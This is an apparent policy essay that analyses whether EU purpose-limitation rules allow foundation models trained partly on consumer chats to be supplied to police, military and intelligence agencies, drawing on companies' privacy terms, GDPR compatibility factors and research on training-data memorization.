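# Purpose limitation for foundation models that serve both consumers and security agencies

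## How one model comes to serve consumers and security agencies

Purpose limitation is a principle of data protection law. An organisation that collects personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, must state its purpose and may not later use the data in ways incompatible with that purpose. The principle developed when organisations kept personal data in files and databases, where a regulator can point to a record and ask who uses it and why.

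Foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks, do not fit this picture well. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train them partly on consumer data, including public posts and, in many cases, people's conversations with chatbots. They then supply the same models, or variants of them, to security agencies (police, border, military and intelligence bodies). The agencies receive a model shaped partly by the words of millions of people, but no customer files. It is unsettled whether purpose limitation applies to what a model has learned from those words, and whether such a model can legitimately move from consumer products into security work.

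### Making a model, and where consumer data enters

A model gets most of its abilities in pretraining. The developer gathers a very large body of text and sets the model to predict, one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), what comes next. The predictions depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that start out random. For a text of N tokens, the developer scores the predictions with a loss:

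L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. A token given a probability of 0.02 adds 3.9 to the sum, while one given 0.5 adds only 0.7. After each batch of text, an algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then shifts all the weights in the direction that lowers it. The developer repeats this step over trillions of tokens. *The Collection Fallacy*, Feldman's comment on how US intelligence law treats AI, explains that the result is a mathematical representation of relationships in the text and not a copy of it, although models sometimes reproduce passages, particularly ones that recur often or look statistically unusual.

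Consumer data enters in bulk at this stage, including data about many people who have never used a chatbot. Developers scrape web pages that contain posts, reviews and forum threads, and *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) identifies data brokers as another source of personal information in commercial training sets.

A pretrained model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. When asked a question, it may produce a list of similar questions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own attempts. Conversations with the public are valuable because they show what people ask, in their own spelling and dialect, and where an answer failed them. A developer can train on whole transcripts, or it can use the user's sentences only as prompts, grade the replies, and adjust the weights toward replies that score well. The difference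 matters for privacy because only whole-transcript training directly trains the model to predict the user's words. Which conversations a company may use depends on its consumer terms and often on a setting that the user controls.

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights in the same way, but on a smaller, specialised body of material. Feldman gives the example of an agency that trains a general model further on its own documents, because a model trained only on the open internet is of little use for a particular national security task. The new material usually comes from the customer rather than from consumers, but fine-tuning starts from the existing weights, so whatever information they contain carries over to the fine-tuned model.

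Retrieval doesn't change a model's weights. The model searches an outside collection while it composes an answer and uses the results in the text. Consumer data can also reach an agency this way, without any training. US agencies buy browsing histories and location data from brokers, and Bang and Gallagher's *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI's role in mass surveillance* describes the growing use of AI to analyse such purchases at scale. Privacy rules at least already describe things like purchased files. Data that reach the agency only inside the weights, if any do, are a harder case.

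### The government versions

A model variant is a version that a company makes from shared weights by training them further, applying different safeguards or hosting them separately. The government products available in late 2026 use all three methods, in combinations that the companies describe only in outline.

Anthropic sells Claude to the public. Its *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) presents custom models for agencies that work in classified environments. These models refuse less often when a user gives them classified material, and they do better with intelligence documents, cybersecurity data and the languages and dialects that matter to national security. Anthropic did not name the base model or the training data, so a reader cannot tell whether the gain in languages came from government texts, consumer conversations or something else.

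In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024 and that the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, has used Claude Gov since March 2025. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. Some agencies have used the commercial version, including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. In 2025 the model refused some of the CDC's prompts until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem.

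Anthropic's position in this market is uncertain. The Pentagon has barred it from military contracts in a dispute over use restrictions. The California court found the measures before it unlawful in August 2026, but a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting a month later, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). By June, parts of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, according to DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (2026).

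OpenAI's offerings to government range from its ordinary commercial product to custom models. *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* (OpenAI, 2025) offered agencies a tailored version of ChatGPT that includes the company's frontier models and that agencies host themselves in Microsoft's Azure cloud. GPT-5.6 models later reached government users through ChatGPT Enterprise, a product for businesses, according to *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026). When OpenAI (2025) brought its government work together as OpenAI for Government, it also offered custom models for national security "on a limited basis", but did not explain how it makes them. Since 31 August 2026 the military has also had ChatGPT Mil, which staff reach through GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, and may use for sensitive but unclassified information. The Pentagon describes it as "a familiar commercial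 experience", as quoted in *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). This suggests that ChatGPT Mil is closely related to the consumer product, but doesn't establish whether the two use the same weights.

The Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) announced Google's Gemini for Government as the portal's first product. By the end of August 2026, the portal had 1.7 million users in a workforce of about three million. Grok, xAI's chatbot, joined as Grok for Government on the same day as ChatGPT Mil. In the Department's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*, officials called xAI's government systems "based on the Grok family of models", which is official but limited evidence of their origin. Press coverage of that announcement also quoted a promise of real-time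 insights from X, the social network. If the Department delivers that feature, consumers' posts will reach military staff through retrieval, whether or not the model was trained on them.

Defense Llama has the clearest lineage. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models for others to download and adapt. Scale AI, a data and defence contractor, made Defense Llama by fine-tuning Llama on military doctrine, international humanitarian law and intelligence community guides. Feldman reports that it is in experimental and operational use on classified US networks. An outsider can at least name the parent model and the kind of material Scale added, though not every source of the text on which Meta trained the parent.

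For the other products, the important unknown is when in training the government version branches off from the consumer model. Developers save copies of the weights during training, so a company could build its government version from the copy saved just after pretraining or from the finished consumer model. The early copy would reflect the pretraining text, including public posts, but not conversations that the company used only in later training. The finished model would reflect both. Pretraining is so expensive that a company is unlikely to train a separate government model from scratch, so the two versions almost certainly share some training. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI said, when announcing its custom models, how much of that shared training used consumers' chats.

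The assurances that accompany these products mostly concern data passing from agencies to consumer models. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that ChatGPT Mil keeps its users' data inside its own environment and that OpenAI will not train on the data. These measures protect what soldiers and officials type from turning up in a consumer chatbot, but they don't cover what consumers typed before the model reached the military.

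How a model is delivered also affects what the company can do afterwards. The California court found that a deployed Claude model does not change on its own, that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down, and that updating it means training a new model to replace it. The agency's copy therefore stays the same if a consumer later deletes a conversation or switches off the training setting. OpenAI keeps more control under its arrangement for classified work. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment in which OpenAI runs and updates the safety systems around the model. That control would make it easier to replace a model, but it does not remove anything from the weights.

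### One conversation

Suppose a woman in Germany tells a consumer chatbot about her debts and her brother's asylum claim, with the setting that allows training on her chats turned on. Her brother has never used the service or agreed to anything. The company trains its next model on a large set of conversations, including hers, and later supplies a variant of that model to a security agency. The company does not give the agency its chat logs. To get those, the agency would need a legal order or some other route, which would work equally well if the company had never trained on any conversations.

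Training might leave a passage of her conversation recoverable from the model. Someone at the agency could then get the model to output her own words, on purpose or by accident.

The model might pass on facts about her brother without repeating any of her sentences. If it had linked his name to an asylum claim, it could state that link in new wording when asked about him. He never had a setting to switch off, and he has more to lose than she does if the agency is a border police force.

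Her chats most likely pass on a slightly better ability to understand conversations like them. Thousands of people write about overdue payments, creditors and relatives waiting for a decision, some in German they learned as adults. Training on their chats adjusts the model's weights so that it predicts and interprets such conversations a little better, and her contribution can't be distinguished from the others. This ability has obvious uses in security work. Citing the *New York Times*, Bang and Gallagher report that Anthropic agreed to let the NSA use its technology on classified material that the agency collects under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the law behind much of its electronic eavesdropping. Analysts who use a model on intercepted messages benefit from its training on private conversations, even if the model can't repeat any of them.

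### The case against the transfer

An opponent of the transfer can state the case in five premises:

1. The company collected the data for purposes that do not include security work.
2. The model still carries the data, or something the company gained from them.
3. Supplying the model to a security agency is therefore a new flow of information, and an inappropriate one.
4. No law permits the change of purpose.
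5. Neither technical separation of the variants nor a contract with the agency cures the problem.

If all five premises hold, the model cannot legitimately pass from the consumer product to the agency. The first three are meant to establish a wrong, and the last two rule out excusing or repairing it.

Premise 1 depends on how a company worded its purposes. A company that told users it would train on their chats to improve its models can reply that it did so, and that finding new customers for a better model is ordinary business. The opponent then has to show either that this wording is too broad to count as a statement of purpose or that it does not cover intelligence and policing. The reply is weaker in the brother's case, because the company told him nothing.

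Premise 2 combines two claims of very different strength. The narrow claim is that a model carries data in recoverable form. Privacy law can deal with this, but it may be true of only a small share of conversations. The broad claim is that a model carries something gained from the data. This is true of nearly every conversation that had any effect in training, but a better grasp of German debt letters is hard to describe as information about anyone. An opponent who proves only the broad claim can't draw conclusions that depend on the narrow one. Feldman's account of training supports those who doubt the premise, because weights cannot be queried, shared or deleted record by record, so rules that presuppose records are hard to apply to them.

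Khlaaf and colleagues take a position closer to the opponent's. They argue that personal data inside commercial models make AI a link between commercial data collection and military targeting, and conclude that it may be necessary to insulate military systems and personal data from commercial foundation models. They worry mainly about national security, in particular that adversaries could use the same capabilities, rather than about the broken expectations of the people who supplied the data. Their evidence also does not demonstrate such a link through a foundation model. Lavender and the other Israeli targeting systems they discuss used personal information but, as they acknowledge, are not foundation models. Their examples with foundation models are proposals and contractors' offerings, none of which traces a particular person's consumer data through a model to a target list.

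Premise 3 needs a standard for what counts as inappropriate, usually contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that judges a flow of information by the norms of the setting it came from. Premise 4 needs a jurisdiction and a kind of agency, since a German police force, a German intelligence service and a US military command answer to different rules. A statute that allowed the transfer would defeat premise 4 without answering the complaint under premise 3 that the woman confided in a chatbot and not in the state.

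Premise 5 depends partly on how the government version was built. If it branched off before the company trained on any chats, it would not contain her words or the facts about her brother, unless someone had also posted them publicly. A contract limits what the agency does with the model but does not change the weights. It might forbid analysts from asking about named asylum seekers, but the model would still use its improved grasp of conversations like hers in every task the contract allowed.

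## What purpose limitation requires and what consumers were told

The case against the transfer rests on the premise that the company collected the data for purposes other than security work. Whether this is true depends on what the law counts as a purpose and on what companies told their users. The woman in the example lives in Germany, so the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, governs what the company does with her chats and the facts she typed about her brother. American users have no equivalent federal rule and rely mostly on consumer-protection law.

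### The rule and its neighbours

Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR, the purpose limitation rule, requires purposes to be "specified, explicit and legitimate" and any later use to be compatible with them. The fullest official commentary is Opinion 03/2013 of the Article 29 Working Party, a group of national regulators that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) replaced in 2018. The opinion concerns the directive that preceded the GDPR, but the wording of the rule has hardly changed, and the EDPB still cites the opinion.

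According to the Working Party, a purpose is specified if the organisation fixes it by the time it collects the data and describes it in enough detail for an outsider to tell which processing it covers. The purpose is explicit if the organisation states it clearly enough that its staff, its regulator and the people concerned all understand it the same way. It is legitimate if it complies with the law in the widest sense, including consumer and employment law. The Working Party considers phrases such as "marketing purposes", "future research" and "improving users' experience" usually too vague without further detail.

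The GDPR requires a company to have a lawful basis for processing personal data, such as consent, a contract or its legitimate interests, as well as a proper purpose. A company may have a sound legitimate interest in training a chatbot and still breach purpose limitation if it uses the same chats to judge whether people will repay a loan. Data minimisation, another GDPR principle, limits an organisation to the data it needs for its purpose but does not restrict the purpose itself. A company could therefore train on very few chats and still do so for an improper purpose.

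Function creep is a looser idea than purpose limitation and has no legal force. It describes a system gradually taking on uses that nobody announced at the start, as when a city installs cameras to charge drivers for using its roads and the police later search the footage for suspects. A consumer chatbot that acquires military customers is a clear case. That alone does not breach purpose limitation, because the rule covers personal data, not systems. Anyone alleging a breach has to show that somebody's data was processed for the new purpose.

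### When a later use is compatible

Under Article 6(4), an organisation may use data for a new purpose if the person consents to it, or if an EU or national law permits the change for certain public ends, security among them. Without either, the organisation must work out whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one. The article lists five things to consider:

- any link between the original purpose and the new one;
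- the context of collection, especially the relationship between the person and the organisation;
- the nature of the data, especially whether they concern criminal convictions or fall into the special categories of Article 9, such as health, religion, political opinions and ethnic origin;
- the possible consequences of the new use for the people concerned;
- the existence of safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation, which replaces names and other direct identifiers with codes.

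Most of this list comes from Opinion 03/2013, in which the Working Party stressed that a different purpose is not automatically incompatible. It also distinguished two ways of reusing data in large-scale analysis. An organisation looking for general trends has considerable freedom, provided it keeps the analysis separate from decisions about the individuals in the data, which the Working Party called functional separation. An organisation that wants to predict how particular people will behave, and to act on the prediction, will almost always need their consent.

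The Court of Justice of the EU applied Article 6(4) in *Digi* (case C-77/21), decided in October 2022. Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, had a server fault in 2018 and copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database. It did not delete the copy when it had finished, and an ethical hacker accessed it the following year. The Hungarian regulator fined the company. The Court held that copying the data into a new database was further processing, so the compatibility test applied. It said the test's factors reflect the need for a concrete, logical and sufficiently close link between the two purposes, and ensure that the new use does not depart from customers' legitimate expectations. Finding and fixing errors in a subscriber database had such a link to the subscribers' contracts, because the errors could have harmed the service they were paying for.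 But keeping the copy for longer than the tests required broke the separate rule on how long an organisation may store data.

A company can cite *Digi* to argue that training on chats to improve a chatbot resembles testing a database to keep a service running. An opponent can reply that the Court linked the testing to the original purpose because it benefited the same customers under the same contract. The training may give the woman in Germany a better chatbot, but she gets no benefit from an agency's copy of the model.

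It also matters when the company decided to serve the agency. If it was already planning a government version when it trained on her chats, then it processed her data partly for that purpose, and Article 6(4) applies to the training whether or not the weights contain personal data. If the company planned to serve only consumers and signed a contract with the agency later, the only new step is delivering the weights. Article 6(4) covers that step only if the weights are themselves personal data, which is disputed.

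### Whether "improving our models" is a purpose

"Improving our models" looks too vague by the standard of 2013. It is similar to "improving users' experience", and an outsider could not tell from it whether the models are getting better at writing clear recipes or at understanding intercepted phone calls. Companies can reasonably answer that a general-purpose model has no single use, and that a developer who listed every possible use in advance would be guessing.

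The French data protection authority, the CNIL, says in its 2024 guidance on developing AI systems that the developer of a general-purpose system can state its purpose by giving the type of system and the functions that are technically feasible. "Development of a generative AI" would not be an acceptable statement of purpose, but a large language model that can answer questions and draft, translate, summarise and correct text would be. The CNIL also recommends, but does not require, that developers state the riskiest foreseeable capabilities, the functions they have ruled out by design and the conditions under which others may use the system.

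The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) took a somewhat stricter line in its 2024 consultation on generative AI. It treats developing a model and building an application on it as separate purposes. It accepts that purposes are harder to define early on, but expects developers to consider how the model could be deployed. A developer that wants to reuse data collected for another purpose first has to check whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one.

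In paragraph 64 of its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, expects some of the context to be clear even when a developer cannot yet fix the purpose of deployment. It wants regulators to ask for a certain degree of detail, including the type of model, its expected functions and any other relevant context the developer already knows. Its examples include whether the developer intends to sell the model to third parties and whether it is building the model mainly for research or for commerce.

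Two years later the EDPB returned to undecided uses in a draft for public consultation, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). Paragraph 50 recommends that the developer of a general-purpose model refer to the objective behind its development, in particular whether that is commercial, public or scientific, and whether it is internal or external to the organisation. A company could meet this recommendation with the words "commercial, for outside customers", which would cover a sale to an intelligence service as well as one to a recipe website. But paragraph 50 concerns legitimate interest, and the guidelines distinguish an interest (the broader benefit that a company seeks) from the purpose of the processing. On purpose limitation, the draft only restates the rule and refers readers back to the 2024 opinion.

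The Court of Justice also expressed doubts about "product improvement" in a 2023 judgment on Meta's collection of data about its users, which the EDPB quotes in its opinion. The Court did not rule out product improvement as a legitimate interest, but doubted that it could outweigh users' rights, given the scale of the processing, its impact and the fact that users could not reasonably expect it. The ruling is about lawful basis, so it does not decide whether "product improvement" is specific enough to serve as a purpose.

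Regulators differ on whether the customer is part of the purpose. The French guidance treats a purpose as a list of functions, so a developer that has announced a model for translating and summarising text has also covered translation for a ministry. The EDPB suggests that the purpose includes the known context of deployment, in which case a developer that already has agencies among its customers should say so. On that reading, the timing counts against Anthropic, because US defence and intelligence agencies were already using Claude in October 2025, when the company's terms allowing training on consumer chats unless the user opts out took effect. Anthropic could hardly have described government deployment as undecided.

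### The consumer terms

Anthropic's wording varies between documents. Its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) lets the company use chats to provide and improve its services and to "develop other products and services", including by training models, unless the user opts out. Its help page *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* makes a narrower promise, that the company uses the data "solely to make Claude better for everyone". The page also promises that Anthropic will not build profiles of people from personal data in the training set or sell the information itself. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) told users that their chats would make the company's safety systems more accurate and help future models with coding, analysis and reasoning.

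On a fair reading, the sentence containing "solely" excludes only direct uses of the data, since the rest of it rules out contacting people, profiling them and marketing to them. It leaves open which customers may buy the improved model, though an opponent might argue otherwise. The word "everyone" is harder for Anthropic to explain, because consumers cannot use Claude Gov and do not benefit from whatever their chats contributed to it. The company can still reply that the same training improved everybody's Claude and that the agencies share in the result.

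OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, last updated in March 2026, tells users that their content makes its models more accurate, better at solving their specific problems, and more capable and safer in general. General capability is the only one of these improvements that plainly extends beyond the user, and it would be useful to any customer.

Google's list of uses is the broadest. In the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, as updated in October 2026, it includes maintaining and improving Google's services, developing new ones, and protecting Google, its users and the public. Google extends all of these uses to the models behind the services. For people in the EU and the UK, it relies on legitimate interests, among them developing new products "that are useful for our users". The notice in force in March 2025 gave readers at least some warning that their private conversations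 fed products for institutions. It stated that Gemini chats also helped to improve Google's enterprise products, "such as Google Cloud", the division that sells computing and AI to organisations, including governments. The list of uses in the October 2026 notice has no such phrase.

Meta gave Europeans a more specific reason. According to its *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025), Meta trains on adults' public posts and comments in the EU, and on people's exchanges with its AI, so that its models better understand European cultures, languages and history. The stated beneficiaries are European people and businesses. This purpose is closer to what the Working Party wanted, and its specificity leaves less room for security work. A model that has learned Bavarian idiom might be useful to an agency that intercepts communications, but the announcement gave readers no indication that such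 an agency was an intended user.

xAI lets logged-in users decide whether it may use their content "to improve our products and services and train our models", in the words of a clause that ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, recorded in November 2026. xAI's *Europe Privacy Policy Addendum* adds public posts on X to the data that the company uses simply to provide its service, which includes generating answers. That wording is wide enough to cover a military user's request for a digest of what people on X are posting. Its breadth is also the reason to doubt that it specifies anything.

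The companies' treatment of consumers and of organisations differs sharply:

| Company | How a consumer can keep chats out of training | What happens to organisations' own inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Switch off a setting; chats that the user rates or that safety systems flag stay available for training | No training by default, with Claude Gov named |
| OpenAI | Opt out, or use temporary chats | No training by default on business products |
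| Google | Switch off Keep Activity, or use temporary chats; chats sent with feedback stay available | Different terms may apply to work accounts |
| Meta | Submit an objection form (EU) | Outside the scope of the European announcement |
| xAI | Choose in the settings when logged in | Separate customer terms, under the 2024 policy |

Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* lists Claude Gov among the commercial products whose inputs and outputs the company does not train on by default. OpenAI's page does not mention governments, but its default of not training on business data covers ChatGPT Enterprise, which government staff also use. xAI's *Privacy Policy* (2024), since superseded, left the handling of business data to each business's contract. An agency's data is therefore excluded from training unless the agency opts in, while consumers of Claude or ChatGPT must opt out to exclude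 theirs.

None of the statements of purpose above names a government as a customer for the model that the chats help train. The consumer documents do mention governments elsewhere. Google's notice mentions them as authorities that may demand a user's data by legal process, and Anthropic's announcement lists Claude for Government among the services not covered by the new consumer terms.

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the privacy policies of six American developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) using categories drawn mainly from California's privacy statute. The policies often lacked essential information about what the companies did. All six developers appeared to train on users' chats by default, and four appeared to include children's chats. Some kept chats indefinitely. Because the study examined only the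 companies' disclosures, it cannot show how much any of these chats contributed to a model, or whether a government variant used them.

What consumers are told also depends on where they live. Open Terms Archive, which records changes to online services' terms, describes in *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech* how LinkedIn began to train on profiles and public posts in the EU, the UK, Canada and elsewhere, with a manual opt-out, after it had already done so in the United States. Americans whose data go into the same model may therefore have had less notice and fewer rights than Germans.

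### Whether consent or notice could cover security use

Consent would allow the new use under Article 6(4), but the GDPR requires consent to be specific, informed, unambiguous and given by a positive act. The Court of Justice held in *Planet49* (2019) that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent. When Anthropic changed its terms in 2025, users who wanted to keep their chats out of training had to uncheck a toggle marked "You can help improve Claude", according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025). Before that, Anthropic had trained on chats only where users switched the setting on, apart from material that they reported or that its safety systems flagged. Wheeler (2025) describes the reversal in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* and quotes the legitimate interest that Anthropic now gives, which is to ensure that AI "has a positive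 impact on society". People with opposing views of intelligence agencies could each use that phrase to justify the use they favor, which suggests that it does not meet the EDPB's requirement that a company articulate its interest clearly and precisely.

A company could get valid consent to security use by asking people separately whether it may train on their chats for models it supplies to police, military and intelligence bodies, and by leaving the box empty until they answer. None of the five companies' terms described above contains such a question. A user who leaves the existing toggle on has, at most, not objected to the company using her chats to improve its chatbots.

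The companies have relied more on notice, which is a weaker instrument. According to the EDPB, withholding information makes it less likely that people expect the processing, but informing them as required does not by itself make that expectation reasonable. A company therefore cannot show that users reasonably expected government use just by pointing to a sentence about government customers in its privacy policy. Regulators also have to consider the relationship between the person and the company, the nature of the service, the setting in which the company collected the data, and the potential further uses of the model.

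Press coverage gives the companies a better argument. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was front-page news in 2026, and users who kept chatting with Claude during it could hardly claim to be surprised that the military uses it. This argument has some force for chats from that period but much less for earlier ones, because the GDPR looks to what a person could reasonably expect when the data was collected. Knowing that the military uses Claude is also very different from expecting one's own chats to contribute to that use.

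People who appear in other people's chats have neither given consent nor received notice. Under Anthropic's terms, a user warrants that she has the rights and permissions the company needs to process what she types. She may well have clicked past this promise, and she cannot consent on behalf of an adult brother. Anthropic's *Notice On Model Training* (2024) did address people who are not users, and according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy* the company has since turned that notice into a Non-User Privacy Policy, but someone who has never used the product has little reason to look for it. Meta does not train on private messages with friends and family unless someone in the conversation shares them with its AI, so one participant can decide for all the others. Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, reports that Facebook's revised policy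 also covers information that other people give Meta's AI about a user. The revision does not apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea.

Scraped posts raise a similar problem on a much larger scale. The EDPB thinks scrapers most probably cannot rely on consent, since they have no relationship with the people concerned, and putting something on an open web page is not consent to scraping. What people can reasonably expect depends on the site. In one EDPB example, a person uploads data to a freely accessible platform that permits scraping and warns its users about it, so she can reasonably expect others to build AI models with the data. In another, the platform blocks scrapers and forbids AI training, so she cannot reasonably expect this. The EDPB also warns that people who know about reuse do not necessarily expect it "for all purposes" or for every company's interests. Both examples cover only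 the development of a model, and leave open whether someone who expects a chatbot to learn from her forum posts must also expect the army to buy it. The draft also excludes a company's own data, so it does not cover Meta's training on posts from Facebook and Instagram.

### Two government tools under Article 6(4)

The result of the compatibility test depends on the tool. Suppose the company already has two German customers in mind when it trains on the woman's chats, so the test applies to the training itself. One is a ministry whose staff will use the model to translate letters and reports. The other is a border police force that will use it to read migrants' files and messages and give each person a risk rating. The court decisions discussed above did not involve facts like these, so what follows applies their reasoning to a new situation.

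**Link between the purposes.** The ministry's use is close to the original one. Her chats taught the model something about everyday German, and the ministry uses that skill for a task that any consumer could give the chatbot. The link is weaker than in *Digi*, because the database tests in that case served Digi's subscribers, whereas the translation tool does not serve her. For the border police, the only link is the model's general command of language. Helping someone with her debts has no concrete connection with rating strangers as risks. If general ability were enough, every use of a language model would be linked to every other, and this factor could not distinguish between them.

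**Context of collection.** She typed her worries into a service that had offered to help, in circumstances much like a private conversation. She would probably not be surprised that offices, including public ones, buy the same assistant. She could reasonably feel differently about the border police using it to rate asylum seekers, since she had written about an asylum claim, among other things. Her brother has no relationship with the company and could not have expected training of any kind, so for him this factor counts against both tools.

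**Nature of the data.** Both tools derive from the same chats, so this factor applies equally to both. Debts are financial information, which the EDPB regards as highly private although it is not a special category. An asylum claim can easily reveal ethnic origin, religion or political opinions, and the Court of Justice held in 2022 that the special categories include data that disclose these indirectly. Processing such data requires an exception under Article 9, even if the new purpose is compatible with the original one. The brother's complaint on this point therefore concerns the training, and he could make it even if the company had no government customers.

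**Consequences.** Using the model for translation in a ministry has practically no effect on either of them, unless the model has memorised something. The border police tool could do serious harm, but mostly to people who never appeared in the training data. Article 6(4) is concerned with the people whose data the company reuses, and the EDPB likewise tells regulators to separate the risks to people in a training set from the risks to people whose data a deployed model processes. This factor therefore leaves out much of the harm the tool could do, and it adds little to the woman's case. Her brother might belong to both groups. If he comes before the border police, a model trained partly on his sister's account of him will help to rate him. But the rating would be based on his police file, not her chat, unless the model had retained the link between his name and his claim.

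Anthropic removes the link between a chat and the user's ID before training and filters or obscures sensitive data, and OpenAI takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training sets. These safeguards may well be enough for the ministry. Its use of the model also resembles the functional separation that the Working Party favoured, because nobody there uses the woman's chats to make decisions about her. At the border police, the same safeguards make her words less likely to appear in the tool's output, but they do not bring the tool's purpose any closer to the one she wrote them for.

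A regulator would weigh these factors together rather than add up a score. The ministry's tool probably passes for the woman. The border police tool probably fails, because it has no concrete link to her conversations and goes against what she could expect. The company would then need her consent or a law that allows the change. Premise 1 is true of both tools, since the company told her about neither, but only the border police tool has an incompatible purpose. Her brother is in a worse position with both tools, because the company would first have to justify training on his asylum claim at all.

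## What a model keeps of its training data

Experiments can test the narrow claim in premise 2, that somebody could recover the woman's words or the facts about her brother from the model. In the results so far, models keep some texts almost word for word and nothing recoverable of most others.

### What counts as memorization

Every model retains something from its training text, even if only how words are spelled. Researchers use the word memorization only for the retention of specific material. They usually test for it by prompting a model with the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage known to be in its training text and checking whether it produces the other 50. Fifty tokens are about 25 words in one widely used dataset, which is long enough to make a match by chance very unlikely.

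Verbatim memorization means that the model, given the start of a training passage, reproduces the rest exactly. The standard test uses greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the most probable next token, so each passage gets a single yes or no. Approximate memorization allows a set number of differences, such as five changed tokens out of fifty. This looser definition matters more for privacy, because a name and address are just as revealing if a comma is misplaced.

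A model can also reveal what a passage says without quoting it. According to *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026), information may remain recoverable even when a system prevents exact reproduction, and the amount of verbatim memorization does not necessarily predict what someone can learn by asking plain questions. A model could therefore pass a test on 50-token strings and still answer a question about the brother's asylum claim.

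Probabilistic memorization replaces the yes or no with a probability. Chatbots usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, work with the chance p that a model, given the start of a passage, produces the rest exactly. It is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

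p = Pr(x₅₁ | x₁ … x₅₀) × Pr(x₅₂ | x₁ … x₅₁) × … × Pr(x₁₀₀ | x₁ … x₉₉)

The product of the token probabilities shrinks quickly. A model that gives each of the 50 tokens a 90% probability produces the whole passage only 0.5% of the time. Even a p of 0.1% means that the model gave the right tokens a probability of about 87% on average, which it hardly ever does for text it has not memorized. Greedy decoding can miss such passages. In one of Hayes and colleagues' examples, it got a single token wrong, where the right token ranked second, but random sampling produced the whole passage 16.2% of the time.

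Extraction means getting memorized text out of a model. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) treats memorization more broadly, as anything that someone could reconstruct by examining the model in any way. A successful extraction therefore proves memorization, but a failed one does not rule it out.

Membership inference, unlike extraction, tests whether a particular record was in the training data. The simplest method calculates the model's loss on the record and classifies it as training data if the loss is unusually low, since models tend to predict text they were trained on slightly better than new text. Whoever runs the test must already have the record. If a police officer had found the woman's message on a seized phone, a positive result would suggest that she had also typed it into the chatbot, but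 the officer would learn nothing more about her debts. Extraction could reveal her message to someone who had never seen it.

It is usually easier to establish that a text was in a model's training data than to extract the text from the model. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained some models on which membership inference scored 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing, while extraction recovered nothing.

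### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues showed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) that a large model can memorize parts of its training text even if, on average, it predicts that text only slightly better than new text. Many developers had taken that small difference to mean that large models hardly memorized anything. The researchers studied GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights trained on 40 gigabytes of web pages. They generated 600,000 samples, ranked them by how likely they were to be memorized, and checked 1,800 by searching the web and asking OpenAI to consult its training data. Of these, 604 contained memorized text. Much of it was news, software licences and error logs, but 16 samples gave the contact details of private individuals.

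One sample reproduced the usernames of six people in an online conversation that appeared in only one training document. A string can occur many times within one document, so this does not necessarily mean that a model will reproduce chats that a company uses once. The random codes that the researchers recovered from single documents occurred 10 to 311 times in those documents. In a related test on web links, GPT-2 reproduced every link in the published list that occurred at least 33 times and none of the three that occurred less often.

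GPT-2 also merged unrelated passages. It generated a news story about a real murder and blamed the killing on a victim of a nightclub shooting that happened three years later. An analyst who relied on such output would have a false accusation against a real person.

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, then measured what makes memorization more likely. They prompted the GPT-Neo models, which have between 125 million and 6 billion weights, with passages from the Pile, the public dataset on which their developers had trained them. Three things increased the share of passages that a model completed exactly:

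- **Size.** A model ten times larger completed 19 percentage points more of the test passages.
- **Repetition.** The models rarely completed passages that occurred only a few times, but often completed those that occurred hundreds of times.
- **Prompt length.** The largest model completed 33% of the passages after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt.

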